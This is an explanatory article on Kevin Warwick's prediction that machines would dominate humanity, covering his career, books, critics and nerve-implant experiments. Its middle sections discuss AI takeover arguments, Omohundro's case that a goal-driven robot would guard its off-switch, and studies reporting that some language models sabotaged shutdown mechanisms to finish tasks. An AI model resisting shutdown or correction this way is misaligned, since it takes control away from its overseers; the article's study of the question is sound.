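# Kevin Warwick's prediction that machines would come to dominate humanity

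## Who Kevin Warwick is and how the prediction reached the public

In the 1990s Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, predicted that machines would become more intelligent than people within decades. He said the machines would then make the decisions and people would be subject to them.

The best-known prediction of machine dominance is Warwick's popular book *March of the Machines*, published on 6 March 1997. The next day, in *Come in humans, your time is up*, Warwick (1997) told readers of a weekly paper for university staff to prepare for slavery, with "human farms and maybe even human pets under the control of machines". As a remedy, he suggested that people could become cyborgs by linking their nervous systems to computers and so sharing in machine intelligence. A cyborg is part organism and part machine, and Warwick uses the word for people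 who extend their abilities with implanted technology. He set out to become one himself, with an identification chip implanted under his skin in 1998 and electrodes in a nerve of his arm in 2002.

### From telephone exchanges to a chair at Reading

Warwick grew up near Coventry, left school at 16 and in 1970 began a six-year stint with the telephone service that is now BT, starting as an apprentice. In *Professor Kevin Warwick*, an interview for the charity Archives of IT, he told Abram (2019) that to qualify for university he read a physics textbook of about 800 pages from cover to cover in his lunch and coffee breaks. He took a first-class degree in electrical and electronic engineering at Aston University in Birmingham. He chose control systems, which he knew nothing about, because communications would have been the easy option for a telephone technician. He then did a doctorate in control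 at Imperial College London.

Warwick worked in control engineering, which deals with keeping machines on target. A controller measures what a heating system or robot arm is doing, compares the reading with the result its designer wants, and sends a correction. If the correction is too late or too strong, the system swings back and forth or moves further and further from the target. Warwick worked first on the theory of using computers as controllers, and then on real heaters and robots.

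Warwick began working on robots that could make choices while he was a lecturer at Newcastle from 1982 to 1985. He and a colleague, Costas Goutis, won a large European grant for a robot that would look into a pot of mixed parts, decide which bolt or screw to take, and pick it up. He then held posts at Oxford and, for a year, at the University of Warwick, before becoming professor and head of the Department of Cybernetics at Reading in the summer of 1988. He left 25 years later to become deputy vice-chancellor for research at Coventry University. In *Vice-Chancellor thanks Professor Kevin Warwick for his service* (2013), the University of Reading credited him with around 600 papers on artificial intelligence, biomedical engineering, robotics and control. He is now an emeritus professor at Coventry, according to *Kevin Warwick*, his author page on Cambridge University Press's blog, Fifteen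 Eighty Four.

Cybernetics, the subject of the Reading chair, is the study of control and communication in machines, animals and people, each treated as a whole system. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener set out its programme in 1948. A passage reproduced in Open University teaching material describes his aim of finding what automatic machines and the human nervous system have in common and building one theory for both. The central idea is feedback, in which a system senses the result of its own action and adjusts the next one. A thermostat works this way, and so does a hand that tightens on a slipping glass.

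Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's work on what networks of artificial nerve cells can compute was one of the early successes of cybernetics. Neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units whose connections change strength with experience, descend from that work. A cybernetics department could therefore study robots, the neural networks that steer them and human nerves as parts of the same subject.

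Reading took this broad view before Warwick came. James Lovelock, who proposed that the Earth regulates itself as one large feedback system, was a visiting professor in the department from 1967 to 1990 (University of Reading, *EC3 James Lovelock and Cybernetics at Reading*, 2023). Fellgett, a Reading professor, emphasised control, communication and the essential role of feedback in *Cybernetics* (1988), a survey published a few months before Warwick arrived. Warwick defined the field more loosely, telling Abram that cybernetics is about humans and machines interacting and that in research "you can do anything, really", so long as the work has some practical side.

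### A department in need of students

That freedom was useful because the department was in trouble. Warwick told Abram that it had about seven academics, too few students and a need for research income, and that the job required "waving a magic wand". He set about making the course more interesting and looked for partners in industry. Many of the projects he joined were about robots that had what he called a machine brain and made decisions for themselves.

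Robots of this kind also made good demonstrations. The news item *Cybernetics and automation* describes a contest to which the department challenged other universities. Pairs of foot-high Lego robots, which found their positions by ultrasound, had 40 seconds to locate a ball and throw it into the opposing half of a tiny volleyball court. In *The latest in silicon implants*, Swain (1998) toured the workshop and saw a machine that played with yo-yos, small robots that chased anything moving, and a large mechanical cat. British reporters and a Japanese television crew had come to watch another Reading robot start a half-marathon, but it soon fell over a kerb.

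It is harder to say how far the department's needs shaped the prediction itself. Speaking three decades after he took the job, Warwick described pressure to offer courses and projects that would attract people and money, but he didn't mention any pressure to take a particular view of the future. Still, the robots gave journalists something to film, and Warwick was happy to talk about what they might lead to. Swain thought he clearly loved the publicity.

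The prediction was in the national press by September 1995. Connor (1995), in *Machines 'could take over planet'*, reported a talk that Warwick gave to the British Association for the Advancement of Science, and introduced him as one of the country's leading experts in cybernetics. Warwick said that a new form of life might displace people, and that "it would be crazy to say it can't happen". Before his book came out, a Mail & Guardian feature on lifelike robots described him as believing that people would end up as robots' pets. By March 1997 he was more definite. In the article that accompanied the book, he said it was "certain" that machines would grow more and more intelligent, and that people "must be ready" for slavery. Two years later an American profile, Salon's *Professor cyborg*, called him the futurist whom British newspapers were most likely to quote on a computer takeover.

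Some of this standing was well earned. Warwick held a chair, had written more than 300 research papers by 2000, as Times Higher Education noted, and ran a laboratory whose robots did learn. But his training was in control engineering, and neither that nor his work with small wheeled robots gave him special knowledge of what machines would do in fifty years. Newspapers seldom distinguished his engineering expertise from expertise in forecasting. In *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, Colton (2000) objected on behalf of a society of British AI researchers that Warwick was "often presented as an AI expert". Warwick later worked closer to that field, co-organising Turing tests in 2008, 2012 and 2014, in which judges hold typed conversations and try to tell a program from a person.

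The 1998 chip brought far more coverage than Warwick had expected. Critics at another university spoke of a Warwick publicity machine. He told Abram that it consisted of his sixteen-year-old daughter, who had finished her exams and was photocopying notes about the implant to send to newspapers. At about the same time, his group had an AI system mixing a pop song with a band. Warwick regarded this as a demonstration of machine creativity and expected it to do well, but hardly anyone was interested.

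### The books and the Christmas Lectures

Warwick (1997) wrote *March of the Machines: Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World* for general readers. Its publisher, Century, advertised that the book included a proposal for an international treaty against the proliferation of such machines, as well as a warning about them. *In the Mind of the Machine*, Andrew's (1999) review for the cybernetics journal *Kybernetes*, described the style as chatty and free of mathematics and remarked that much of the text was about the robots at Reading. *Kevin Warwick*, an author note from the bookseller Alibris, puts hardback sales above 20,000. This figure is promotional, but not implausible given how much press the book received.

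Andrew was reviewing the paperback, Warwick's *In the Mind of the Machine* (1998), which Arrow issued that September, within weeks of the first implant, to reach a wider market. Andrew calls it a slightly revised version of *March of the Machines*, so anyone who cites the two as separate statements of the prediction is counting one book twice. The packaging was milder, however. The new subtitle, *The Breakthrough in Artificial Intelligence*, dropped the claim that robots would rule the world, and the publisher's description lost its line about robots as intelligent as humans "in 10 years". The University of Illinois Press later published an American edition, Warwick's *March of the Machines* (2004), which combined the original title with the paperback's subtitle.

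In February 2000 the American magazine *Wired* put Warwick on its cover and ran his essay *Cyborg 1.0* (2000), which argues for merging with machines and begins, "I was born human. But this was an accident of fate". His next book, *QI: The Quest for Intelligence*, appeared that year. It asked what intelligence is and whether anyone can measure it, and often criticised IQ tests. According to Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines* (2000), the book also discusses machine dominance and presents merger as the only hope. The reviewer, Sian Griffiths, had sat between Warwick and the feminist writer Andrea Dworkin at the Edinburgh Book Festival earlier that year. Dworkin made a remark about mad scientists, and Warwick calmly went on describing his next implant.

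Warwick got his largest platform in December 2000, when the Royal Institution chose him to give its Christmas Lectures. The Institution, a London body for public science, has held the lectures for young people since Michael Faraday began them in 1825. Warwick's series was called *The Rise of the Robots*. *The prophet speaks* (2000), an amused report in Times Higher Education, noted that the Institution's pamphlet quoted an actress from the television series *The X-Files*, who had called him "Britain's leading prophet of the robot age". London's Screen Archives' *RI 6 Christmas Lectures Kevin Warwick 2000-1 Rise of the Robots* lists the five lectures as "Anatomy of an Android", "Hypersense", "Remote Robots", "Bionic Body" and "I Robot". They began on 14 December, and Channel 4 scheduled the first for Boxing Day.

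The lectures were meant to interest children in science, not to showcase Warwick's research, said Alan Winter, the institution's director of operations. He was responding to AI researchers who had protested at the choice of lecturer, in Times Higher Education's *Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility* (2000). Warwick seems to have pitched the lectures accordingly. In *The race to control the robot*, written for teachers before the lectures, he left open whether the future would be Robocop or the Terminator, and promised that children who grew up with robotics would "control what happens to us all", whereas in 1997 he had expected machines to be in control. One parent who watched the whole series with a son found it balanced and thought-provoking, according to a letter in Times Higher Education, *A Christmas cheer* (2001).

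In *I, Cyborg*, first published in 2002, Warwick tells the story of his implants in the first person and presents them as a test of whether people can avoid becoming obsolete. The scholar Otto's *Dreaming of Cyborgs, Sex, and Catastrophe* uses Warwick's description of himself as "the first human entering into a Cyber World" as an epigraph. Warwick's *Artificial Intelligence: The Basics* (2011) is a short textbook for newcomers to the field.

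### Other forecasters of the time

Other researchers also expected machines to overtake people. In 2000 Warwick claimed common ground with three Americans, Hans Moravec, Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil, who disagreed about how to respond to the prospect. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that humanity would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He welcomed this, expecting "not oblivion" but a world he was willing to call supernatural. He thought of the machines as heirs, as the title of his *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) suggests. Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was frightened. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would make humans an endangered species, and he wanted researchers to give up work on technologies that can copy themselves.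 The inventor Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that these developments were inevitable and that the sensible course was ethical guidelines and oversight. Another AI researcher, Hugo de Garis, asked in *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989) who or what was to be the dominant species, and called for a world conference on the question. In a later essay, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, he described a coming war between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who would kill the Cosmists to prevent it. Warwick's mood was closest to Joy's. "I believe in the doom and gloom, unfortunately," he told Salon. But he went on building robots that learned, and put his hope in joining people to machines.

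## The argument that machines would rule, and the robots offered as support

Warwick's case for machine dominance, as he made it in the March 1997 article and in *March of the Machines*, comes down to six premises:

1. People dominate other species because they are more intelligent, not because they are stronger or faster.
2. Machine intelligence can spread across networks and go on growing, while a brain has to fit inside a skull.
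3. Machines will therefore become more intelligent than people, even if they never think or feel as people do.
4. Companies and armed forces will give these machines power over the physical world, because it pays or because a rival is doing it.
5. People will be unable to switch the machines off, because they will depend on them.
6. A being with more intelligence and more power may treat people as people now treat animals.

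In a shorter version of the argument, Warwick told the interviewer Roy Christopher that people hold their position on Earth through intelligence "coupled with the power to do something about it", so anything with more of both will probably take over. In the article, Warwick imagined a human born with 1,000 times the normal brainpower, and remarked that everyone else could drop this person into the Thames one night and sleep soundly. By this example, ordinary people can defeat a vastly superior mind if they act while they still have power over it. He also thought that networked machines with no physical reach could do no more than run the banks, the stock exchange and trade, although that is already a good deal of power. His argument therefore depends less on how intelligent machines become than on whether people would arm them and then be unable to disarm them.

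### The world in 2050

The book's second chapter, "In the Year 2050", describes life under the machines. Fehlinger (1999) copied long passages from the paperback into a mailing-list post headed *Re: MEDIA: Professor cyborg*. The machines keep people as labourers because people can follow simple orders and climb into awkward places. They castrate the labourers and trim their brains to remove anger, depression and abstract thought. Labourers start work at age 12 and work almost 16 hours a day, in camps with very little light or heat. Most wear out by 27 or 28, and the machines then incinerate them. A few wild humans live underground to escape the poison gas that the machines spread over whole regions. Andrew notes that Warwick offered this as a worst case, and that a later chapter adds machines hunting people for sport and staging gladiatorial combats.

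Warwick modelled the machines' treatment of people on farming. People keep animals for meat, milk or work, so he needed a reason for machines to keep people, and he chose labour on rough ground. But machines far more intelligent than people could presumably build a better climber than an exhausted human. The chapter vividly shows how badly people might fare under rulers who didn't care about them, but it gives little reason to expect that machines would keep slaves.

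### What "more intelligent" means

Warwick told Salon that machines were already ahead of people in calculation, speed, memory and logic, and that they could sense ultrasound, infrared, X-rays and gamma rays. He still needed a reason to think that these advantages would let machines control people. Andrew noticed that for most of the book Warwick supplied this link by definition, since he "equates intelligence with the power to dominate". On that definition, it is trivially true that the most intelligent beings will dominate. But a fast calculator with a large memory then doesn't count as intelligent unless it can dominate, so Warwick's examples no longer support his conclusion. Don Braben, who reviewed the book for New Scientist in May 1997, also complained that Warwick had failed to define a slippery concept on which his whole argument depended.

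Three years later, in *QI*, Warwick proposed a single theory to cover human, animal and artificial intelligence. He described intelligence as "a complex multi-dimensional facility" and as subjective, according to the review in Times Higher Education. People can adapt his "hypersphere" test, named after the counterpart of a sphere in more than three dimensions, to their own view of what matters.

This removes the circularity, because one can now measure a machine's memory or reasoning without asking whether it dominates anyone. It also removes the simple ranking that the 1997 argument relied on. Suppose a machine is far better than a person at arithmetic and recall, but far worse at handling objects and guessing people's intentions. On a subjective account, someone who cares most about calculation will rank the machine first, someone who cares most about dealing with objects and people will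 rank the person first, and neither is wrong. Yet in the same book Warwick wrote that people, having lived by the sword of intelligence, would die by it "in the hands of robots".

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also reject a single scale. They expect AI to be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. Warwick's argument can still hold if it is based on the abilities that decide who is in charge, rather than on general intelligence. These include planning, persuading people, getting hold of money or weapons, and hiding one's intentions. A machine could be better than humans at all of these and still be poor at much else. This is probably also the best answer to Braben, since an army can lose to a better strategist even if no one has defined intelligence.

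### Why neither side would switch off

In the article, Warwick asked readers to imagine a defence system that answers an attack with missiles or pilotless aircraft, without any human decision. An intelligent system might decide to fire first, especially if the enemy had one as well. A side that switched its system off would be left exposed. He also thought the internet was too big, and people too dependent on it, for anyone to turn it off.

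The military case resembles the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. In this example, two states, A and B, each decide whether to leave an automated defence system running. The payoffs in this table are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

| | B switches off | B leaves it on |
|---|---|---|
| **A switches off** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A leaves it on** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B switches off its system, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by leaving its own on. If B leaves its system on, A gets 0 by switching off and 1 by leaving its own on. A therefore does better by leaving its system on whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both systems stay on and each state gets 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got by both switching off. This can happen even if neither government trusts its machines.

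An enforceable agreement to switch off would help, but a promise alone would not, because each side gains a point by breaking it. Suppose a state that leaves its system on loses 2 points as a penalty. It then gets 2 instead of 4 if the other side has switched off, and −1 instead of 1 if the other side has not, so switching off is better in both cases. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty must exceed 2 points to have this effect. Warwick called for an anti-proliferation treaty in the book. Inspection would be the hard part, since a program is easier to hide than a missile silo.

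The table also assumes that each state fears its rival more than its own machines. Leaders who believed Warwick might assign different values. If the danger of losing control cut the value of being the only state with such a system from 4 to 2, each state would prefer to switch its system off as long as the other did. Both systems could still end up staying on, but proof that one state had switched off would be enough to persuade the other to do the same. The arms race is therefore hardest to stop when governments either dismiss the prediction or accept it but consider the enemy a worse danger.

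Business can produce the same pressure without any enemy. Andrew thought Warwick worried most about networks that deal directly on the stock market, where human checks would cause delays. But Andrew also pointed out that an ordinary bug can badly harm people who depend on such systems, even if the machines never try to take control.

### Self-preservation

On Andrew's reading, Warwick expected the threat to come from machines that acquire a goal of self-preservation, either because somebody builds it in, as with autonomous weapons, or because it evolves. Warwick argued in the book that machines able to modify themselves might gradually develop a "will to survive", and that those that did would be more likely to resist being turned off.

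The AI researcher Steve Omohundro reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk from March 2008, he described a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It plays no more games if someone turns it off, so any plan that allows this scores very low by its own measure. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the robot will win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if someone unplugs it. If it ignores the plug, it has an even chance of being unplugged and can expect 500 wins. If guarding the plug means winning 20 fewer games but cuts the risk to one in ten, it can expect nine-tenths of 980 wins, or 882, so a robot that picks the plan with the most expected wins will guard the plug.

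Warwick treats self-preservation as an extra goal that must somehow get into the machine, whereas Omohundro argues that it follows from almost any goal, provided the machine can foresee a shutdown and act to prevent it. Designing a machine without a survival instinct would therefore address Warwick's worry but not Omohundro's.

Omohundro also explained why the result would be harmful. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he wrote that the chess robot would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess tutors, and that nothing in its goal counts against robbing a bank or killing the person who keeps trying to unplug it. Warwick pointed to the way people treat animals, but did not explain why machines that people had built for their own purposes would end up working against them. He came closer in 2019, when he told Abram that a military machine that learns to tell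 friends from enemies might classify its owners as enemies. This is a good example, but the fault is a false belief, and Warwick himself said that a fairly simple machine could make the mistake.

Omohundro's argument also has gaps. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that a machine may have several goals, including respecting what people want, and that staying switched on need not outweigh the others. Anyone who fears a catastrophe also has to show that a machine would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause one, but a catastrophe would wreck many of the goals it might have. Omohundro would accept part of this, since his remedy was to build cooperative goals into machines and back them with law.

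By 2025 researchers could test the idea on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can carry out tasks on a computer. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, gave thirteen models a simple task and warned them that a shutdown was coming. Several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the task, and some did so even when explicitly told to leave it alone. The results varied greatly with the model and the wording of the instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), found that the resistance vanished in the models they tested once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority over the task. They thought unclear instructions were a simpler explanation than a survival drive.

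Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but comes from narrow and artificial experiments. The rating does not mean that the danger is unlikely, and they noted that newer models had already surpassed the ones in the studies. The models that resisted shutdown in Schlatter and colleagues' experiments were finishing a task, which is closer to Omohundro's chess robot than to a will to survive.

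### Loyal machines and human purposes

Andrew thought that Warwick had made the wrong comparison. Although a network can expand in a way that a brain can't, a group of rogue machines would face human brains working together with all the machines that had stayed loyal, which he thought made a takeover "rather less likely". V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva, who discussed the book in the journal Human Physiology in 2000, likewise expected people to turn other machines against the rebels. This is a strong objection, so long as people can tell which machines are loyal. But if the loyal machines run the same software as the rebels, they may share the same fault, and people could do little to help them in a battle that lasts seconds.

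Medvedev and Aldasheva, who called the prediction "grossly exaggerated", also regarded machines as artificial human organs that extend what people do. They expected programmers to give machines human goals, and thought the occasional machine that went wrong would be no worse than a human maniac. People would certainly try to give machines human goals, but the chess robot has exactly the goal a person gave it. The comparison with a maniac is weak too, because a program, unlike a maniac, can run in thousands of copies.

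John Durant made a similar point in the New Statesman in April 1997: "we use the machines; they don't use us". That was true of the computers of 1997, and Warwick could reply that he was writing about later ones. Another passage that Durant picked out is harder to defend. Warwick wrote that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match after showing him in the first game that it was the better player. Deep Blue searched for strong moves and had no goal that losing on purpose could have served. This is a serious error because readers of the book have to rely on Warwick's judgement of what machines will do.

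Durant also wondered why someone who believed all this continued the research. The same tension appeared in Salon, where Warwick said that people would be "crazy and stupid" to give machines power over how the world operates, then described how he was making robots more intelligent. He could fairly have answered that small robots in a pen have no such power.

### The Seven Dwarfs

Those robots were the Seven Dwarfs, which the book discusses at length. Warwick told Salon that they proved a critical point, that robots "aren't just programmed to do what you want them to do". *Robot Teachers*, a report by Goldbaum from the University at Buffalo, describes two of them as three-wheeled machines about six inches square. Four ultrasonic sensors measured the distance to nearby objects, much as a bat does. The Reading team gave the robots two rules: going forward is good, and moving away from objects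 is good. The robots had to discover for themselves which movements would achieve this.

The robots learned to avoid walls by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. Suppose a robot senses a wall close on its left. If it turns left, it gets closer to the wall, and the program records a punishment that makes a left turn less likely the next time the sensors give that reading. If it turns right, a reward makes a right turn more likely. After enough attempts, the robot avoids walls, although nobody has written an instruction for when to turn.

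Ian Kelly and David Keating, who did much of this work at Reading, tested whether robots would learn faster by sharing experience. In *Mutual learning by autonomous mobile robots* (1997), Kelly, Keating and Warwick passed one robot's experiences to a second, which learned to avoid obstacles more quickly and robustly than the first. In *Faster learning of control parameters through sharing experiences of autonomous mobile robots* (1998), Kelly and Keating had two robots teach each other, and they learned faster and more consistently than a robot working alone. In *Increased learning rates through the sharing of experiences* (1998), Kelly and Keating tried groups of two and four robots and found that learning was faster with more robots.

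In shared experience learning, each robot broadcasts the situation it was in, what it tried and the reward it got, and the others adjust themselves as if they had done the same thing. Kelly also found, in his doctoral thesis *The Development of Shared Experience Learning in a Group of Mobile Robots*, that reward and punishment together worked best, and that reward alone worked much better than punishment alone. When he tried to make the robots flock, they clumped together until he introduced a leader.

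In the best-known demonstration, a robot at Reading called Bashful and another at Buffalo called Happy took turns teaching each other over the internet, with radio links to computers at each end. Goldbaum reports that Happy stood still while it received the lesson, moved erratically at first, and was soon gliding around its enclosure without touching the cardboard wall. Then it began bumping into the wall, perhaps because of a slippery floor or dust on its wheels, and after a few moments it slowed down and adapted. Andrew thought problems of this sort made it worthwhile to build real robots, because people who simulate robots on a computer tend to assume that floors and objects are more uniform than they are.

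The experiments support one part of Warwick's argument on a small scale. The robots could send each other what they had learned by radio, which people can't do with a skill such as riding a bicycle, and a larger group learned faster. The experiments also show that a machine can behave in ways that nobody programmed. But the Reading team chose what counted as success, and the robots only learned how to achieve it. To take over, a machine would need goals that conflicted with those of its makers and the means to pursue them against opposition, and the Dwarfs' task didn't test for either.

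Andrew reports that Warwick acknowledged that the Dwarfs fell very far short of any machine that could challenge people. The publisher of the 2004 edition of Warwick's book was less careful, and advertised robots that "behave as they wish with regard to human beings". A Dwarf had four distance sensors, so it could hardly have told a human being from a cardboard wall. Some of the robots looked for a recharging station when they ran low on power, which was about the closest they came to self-preservation. When someone switched off Happy or Bashful, it lost everything the other had taught it and could not prevent this.

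## The case for merging with machines, and the implant experiments

Warwick called for a treaty against dangerous machines but put more faith in people merging with machines. He expected machines to surpass people as they are now. Someone with a brain linked to a computer, he reasoned, would have the computer's abilities as well as their own, and could therefore keep up with machines and go on making the decisions. In 2019 he told BBVA OpenMind, a science site run by a Spanish bank, that enhancement with AI was "the way we have to go", because otherwise the machines would decide.

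In *Homo Technologicus*, Warwick (2016) listed six things that a person linked to a machine might be able to do: calculate fast, consult the internet at once, have memories of things they never experienced, sense ultrasound or infrared, think in more than three dimensions, and communicate directly from brain to brain. Phones can already calculate and look up facts, and instruments already turn infrared and ultrasound into pictures. Direct communication between brains would be new, and Warwick considers speech a very poor channel because it reduces feelings, colours and ideas to simple pressure waves.

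Thinking in many dimensions is the weakest of the benefits Warwick proposes. In *Superhuman Enhancements via Implants*, Warwick (2020) suggested that people find space travel hard because they think in three dimensions, and that minds able to handle hundreds might cross the universe "Star Trek style". But mathematicians already calculate in hundreds of dimensions, and this has not made travel to the stars any easier.

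Warwick accepted that merger would not save everyone. In *I, Cyborg* he wrote that nobody would have to become a cyborg, but that "those who remain as mere humans are likely to become a sub-species", a passage quoted in a 2002 review in the London Review of Books. *The Cyborg Revolution* (Warwick, 2014) was calmer. It surveyed the kinds of cyborg that were already practical, mostly from his own experiments, and gave an overview of their uses and ethics. Two years later, in *Homo Technologicus*, he imagined a cow mooing in a room full of people, who ignore her, remove her and soon kill her. He expected enhanced people to do the same to an ordinary human who objected to their plans. In 2020 he thought the best an ordinary human could hope for was to become a superhuman's pet.

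This is close to the fate he predicted in 1997 for humans under the machines, which also included being kept as pets. Merger therefore keeps only people who have linked themselves to machines in control. Warwick acknowledged this in 2020, writing that he would be very happy with the situation "as long as I am myself a superhuman". He also told BBVA OpenMind that he expected society to use the technology for financial and political gain rather than share it evenly.

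### The chip of 1998

The first experiment tested very little of this argument. EBSCO's *Kevin Warwick Becomes First Human Being to Have Microchip Implanted* reports that on 24 August 1998 Warwick received an RFID implant, a chip that sends an identifying code by radio when a reader is near. His family doctor, George Boulos, placed it under the skin of his left arm in a glass capsule 23 mm long, with no contact with the nerves. Warwick told Abram that the capsule went into his arm because he could wave it about if a reader missed the signal. The team had tried to sterilise one capsule in boiling water, but it exploded, so Boulos heated the next one in an oven.

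The implant had no battery. The Mail & Guardian explained that when Warwick walked through a doorway, a coil in the capsule drew power from the reader's radio field and sent out a signal from a 64-bit chip. The building's computer recognised him, opened doors, switched on lights and greeted him by name. Boulos took the capsule out after nine days.

In December 2000, Colton, writing for the committee of the AISB, the British society for artificial intelligence researchers, objected that a badge on Warwick's shirt would have had the same effect. The Christian Science Monitor's *Microchip Under His Skin* had made much the same point within two weeks of the operation, using the example of a smart card in a jacket pocket. They were right about what the chip did, since the Reading building already recognised and tracked people by their smart cards, and the implant did the same job from inside his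 arm. Warwick wrote in *Wired* that he wanted to find out whether information could pass to and from an implant, but pet owners already used implanted chips to identify their animals.

Warwick replied to the AISB in Times Higher Education that the Christmas Lectures were about exciting children, but he did not address the badge. He had already given a better answer in 1998, when he told the Monitor that what he could do was "fairly limited" but showed some of the possibilities. He also thought having the chip inside him changed how the link felt. He told Swain that he and the computer had been like Siamese twins, and that when the chip came out he felt he was losing a friend.

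A badge might not have had that effect, but nobody tested one. A fair test would have compared nine days with the implant to nine days with a badge, preferably in people less enthusiastic than Warwick about merging with machines. Even if the feeling was real, it doesn't show that the chip made Warwick more capable.

### The nerve implant of 2002

The second implant did reach the nerves. *The application of implant technology for cybernetic systems* (Warwick, Gasson and colleagues, 2003) describes a study of one healthy volunteer, Warwick himself, from 14 March to 18 June 2002. The device was an electrode array developed in Utah, a block 4 mm square with 100 spikes that can record from nerve fibres and stimulate them. Warwick told Abram that the array was not approved for human use, and that he had obtained some by signing a note saying his group would not use them in people. Peter Teddy,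 a neurosurgeon in Oxford, nevertheless agreed to go ahead.

In a two-hour operation, surgeons used air pressure to fire the array into the median nerve near Warwick's left wrist. This nerve carries feeling from much of the hand and movement signals to some of its muscles. The surgeons ran wires under the skin to an exit point further up the arm. Warwick had hoped to implant the electronics as well, but one surgeon refused to put in anything the size of a cigarette packet. Warwick (2007) later explained that he chose the arm because it was a little safer than the brain.

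The link worked in both directions. When Warwick opened or closed his hand, the electrodes picked up the nerve signals and a computer turned them into commands. The computer also sent pulses of current into the nerve, and he learned to recognise them. In the tests he wore a blindfold, heard a click, and had to say whether a pulse had come with it. According to his 2020 account, he was right 70% of the time after one week and 100% after two, when guessing would have given 50%.

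Warwick didn't say how many clicks there were, so it's unclear how likely he was to reach the first figure by guessing. A person guessing would get at least 14 of 20 clicks right about once in 17 attempts, but at least 70 of 100 only about once in 25,000. The perfect score is harder to attribute to luck, since he was doing the tests for about two hours a day. The 2003 paper also reports that his response to stimulation improved considerably during the trial.

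Once Warwick could feel the pulses, the group used them to carry information. Sensors on the fingertips of a prosthetic hand measured its grip, and the pulses came faster as the grip tightened. Blindfolded, he could use the hand to hold an object with suitable force. He then repeated this over the internet from Columbia University in New York, with the hand in Reading, and soon got used to a delay of a fraction of a second. He also drove an electric wheelchair by opening and closing his own hand to choose a speed or direction from a menu.

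To give Warwick an extra sense, the group put ultrasonic sensors on a baseball cap and made the pulses come faster as objects got closer. Almost at once, he could judge distances with his eyes covered. When a researcher suddenly moved a board towards him, he was frightened because he could tell something was coming fast but not what it was.

On 10 June 2002, Boulos pushed two fine needle electrodes into a nerve in Irena Warwick's arm. She had no array, although Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters* reported that she had agreed to "a similar implant". Each time she closed her hand, her husband's nerve received a pulse and he shouted "Yes". Observers who could see her hand checked his answers. He made no mistakes, and the test also worked in the other direction. As the observers were leaving, he felt two quick pulses that she had sent him without telling anyone.

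Vice's *Man as Machine* described these signals as Morse code sent "from brain to brain", and Warwick's group titled a 2004 paper on the work *Thought communication and control*. Both descriptions are misleading, because the electrodes were in the couple's arms and the only message was that a hand had closed. If Irena Warwick had chosen once a second whether to close her hand, she could have sent at most one bit a second, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. The London Review of Books remarked that the first married couple to link their nervous systems were Adam and Eve, who did it by holding hands.

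The 2002 study is good evidence that a two-way link with a human nerve can work for about three months. Warwick had no infection and no noticeable loss of feeling or movement, and the surgeons removed the implant because the connection through his skin was wearing out. But one unharmed volunteer is weak evidence that the operation is safe for others, since even an operation that injured 95% of people would leave one in twenty unharmed.

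The badge objection applies here too, at least for a healthy person, because a glove with a switch in it could have steered the wheelchair and a buzzer on the skin could have signalled distance. An implant is much more useful to someone without a hand. None of the trials measured whether Warwick could reason, remember or calculate better with the array than without it. The computer also had no aims of its own for him to control.

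Warwick and his colleagues at Reading also grew networks of rat neurons, typically about 150,000 cells, on a bed of electrodes and connected them to a small robot body through which they could sense their surroundings and move. With surgeons in Oxford, they trained AI systems on electrical recordings from the brains of people with Parkinson's disease. They hoped to predict tremors, so that a stimulator in the brain would need to act only occasionally. In 2010 Mark Gasson, a Reading colleague who had worked on the 2002 implant, infected an RFID chip in his own hand with a computer virus and showed that it could spread to the system that read the chip. People who hope to stay in control by linking themselves to computers would therefore also have to protect the link from intruders.

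### Implants for patients

Warwick told Abram in 2019 that he was surprised to know of no further experiments on enhancement, the use of implants to give healthy people new abilities. Research on therapy, which restores lost abilities, had moved faster. In 2006 researchers reported that a paralysed man had moved a cursor and a prosthetic arm through a brain-computer interface, which passes signals between a brain and a computer. His implant was the same kind of array Warwick had used, but it was in the part of the brain that controls movement. Later patients used this kind of array to feed themselves with a robot arm, or to move their own paralysed hand through a sleeve that stimulated the hand's muscles.

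Engineers have also worked on the fault that ended Warwick's experiment. *First-in-human implementation of a bidirectional somatosensory neuroprosthetic system with wireless communication* (2025) describes a system for people who have lost an arm or hand. It sends touch signals to the nerves and records from the muscles without wires through the skin. Neuralink, co-founded by Elon Musk, put its first brain implant in a paralysed man in January 2024, and he used it to move a cursor and play chess.

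A healthy person can already do these things by hand, so they would take a similar risk for much less benefit. This makes brain surgery hard to justify for enhancement. When Warwick hoped to get his own brain implant, the engineer Charles Higgins told Scientific American that Warwick might struggle to find a doctor willing to do it without a medical reason.

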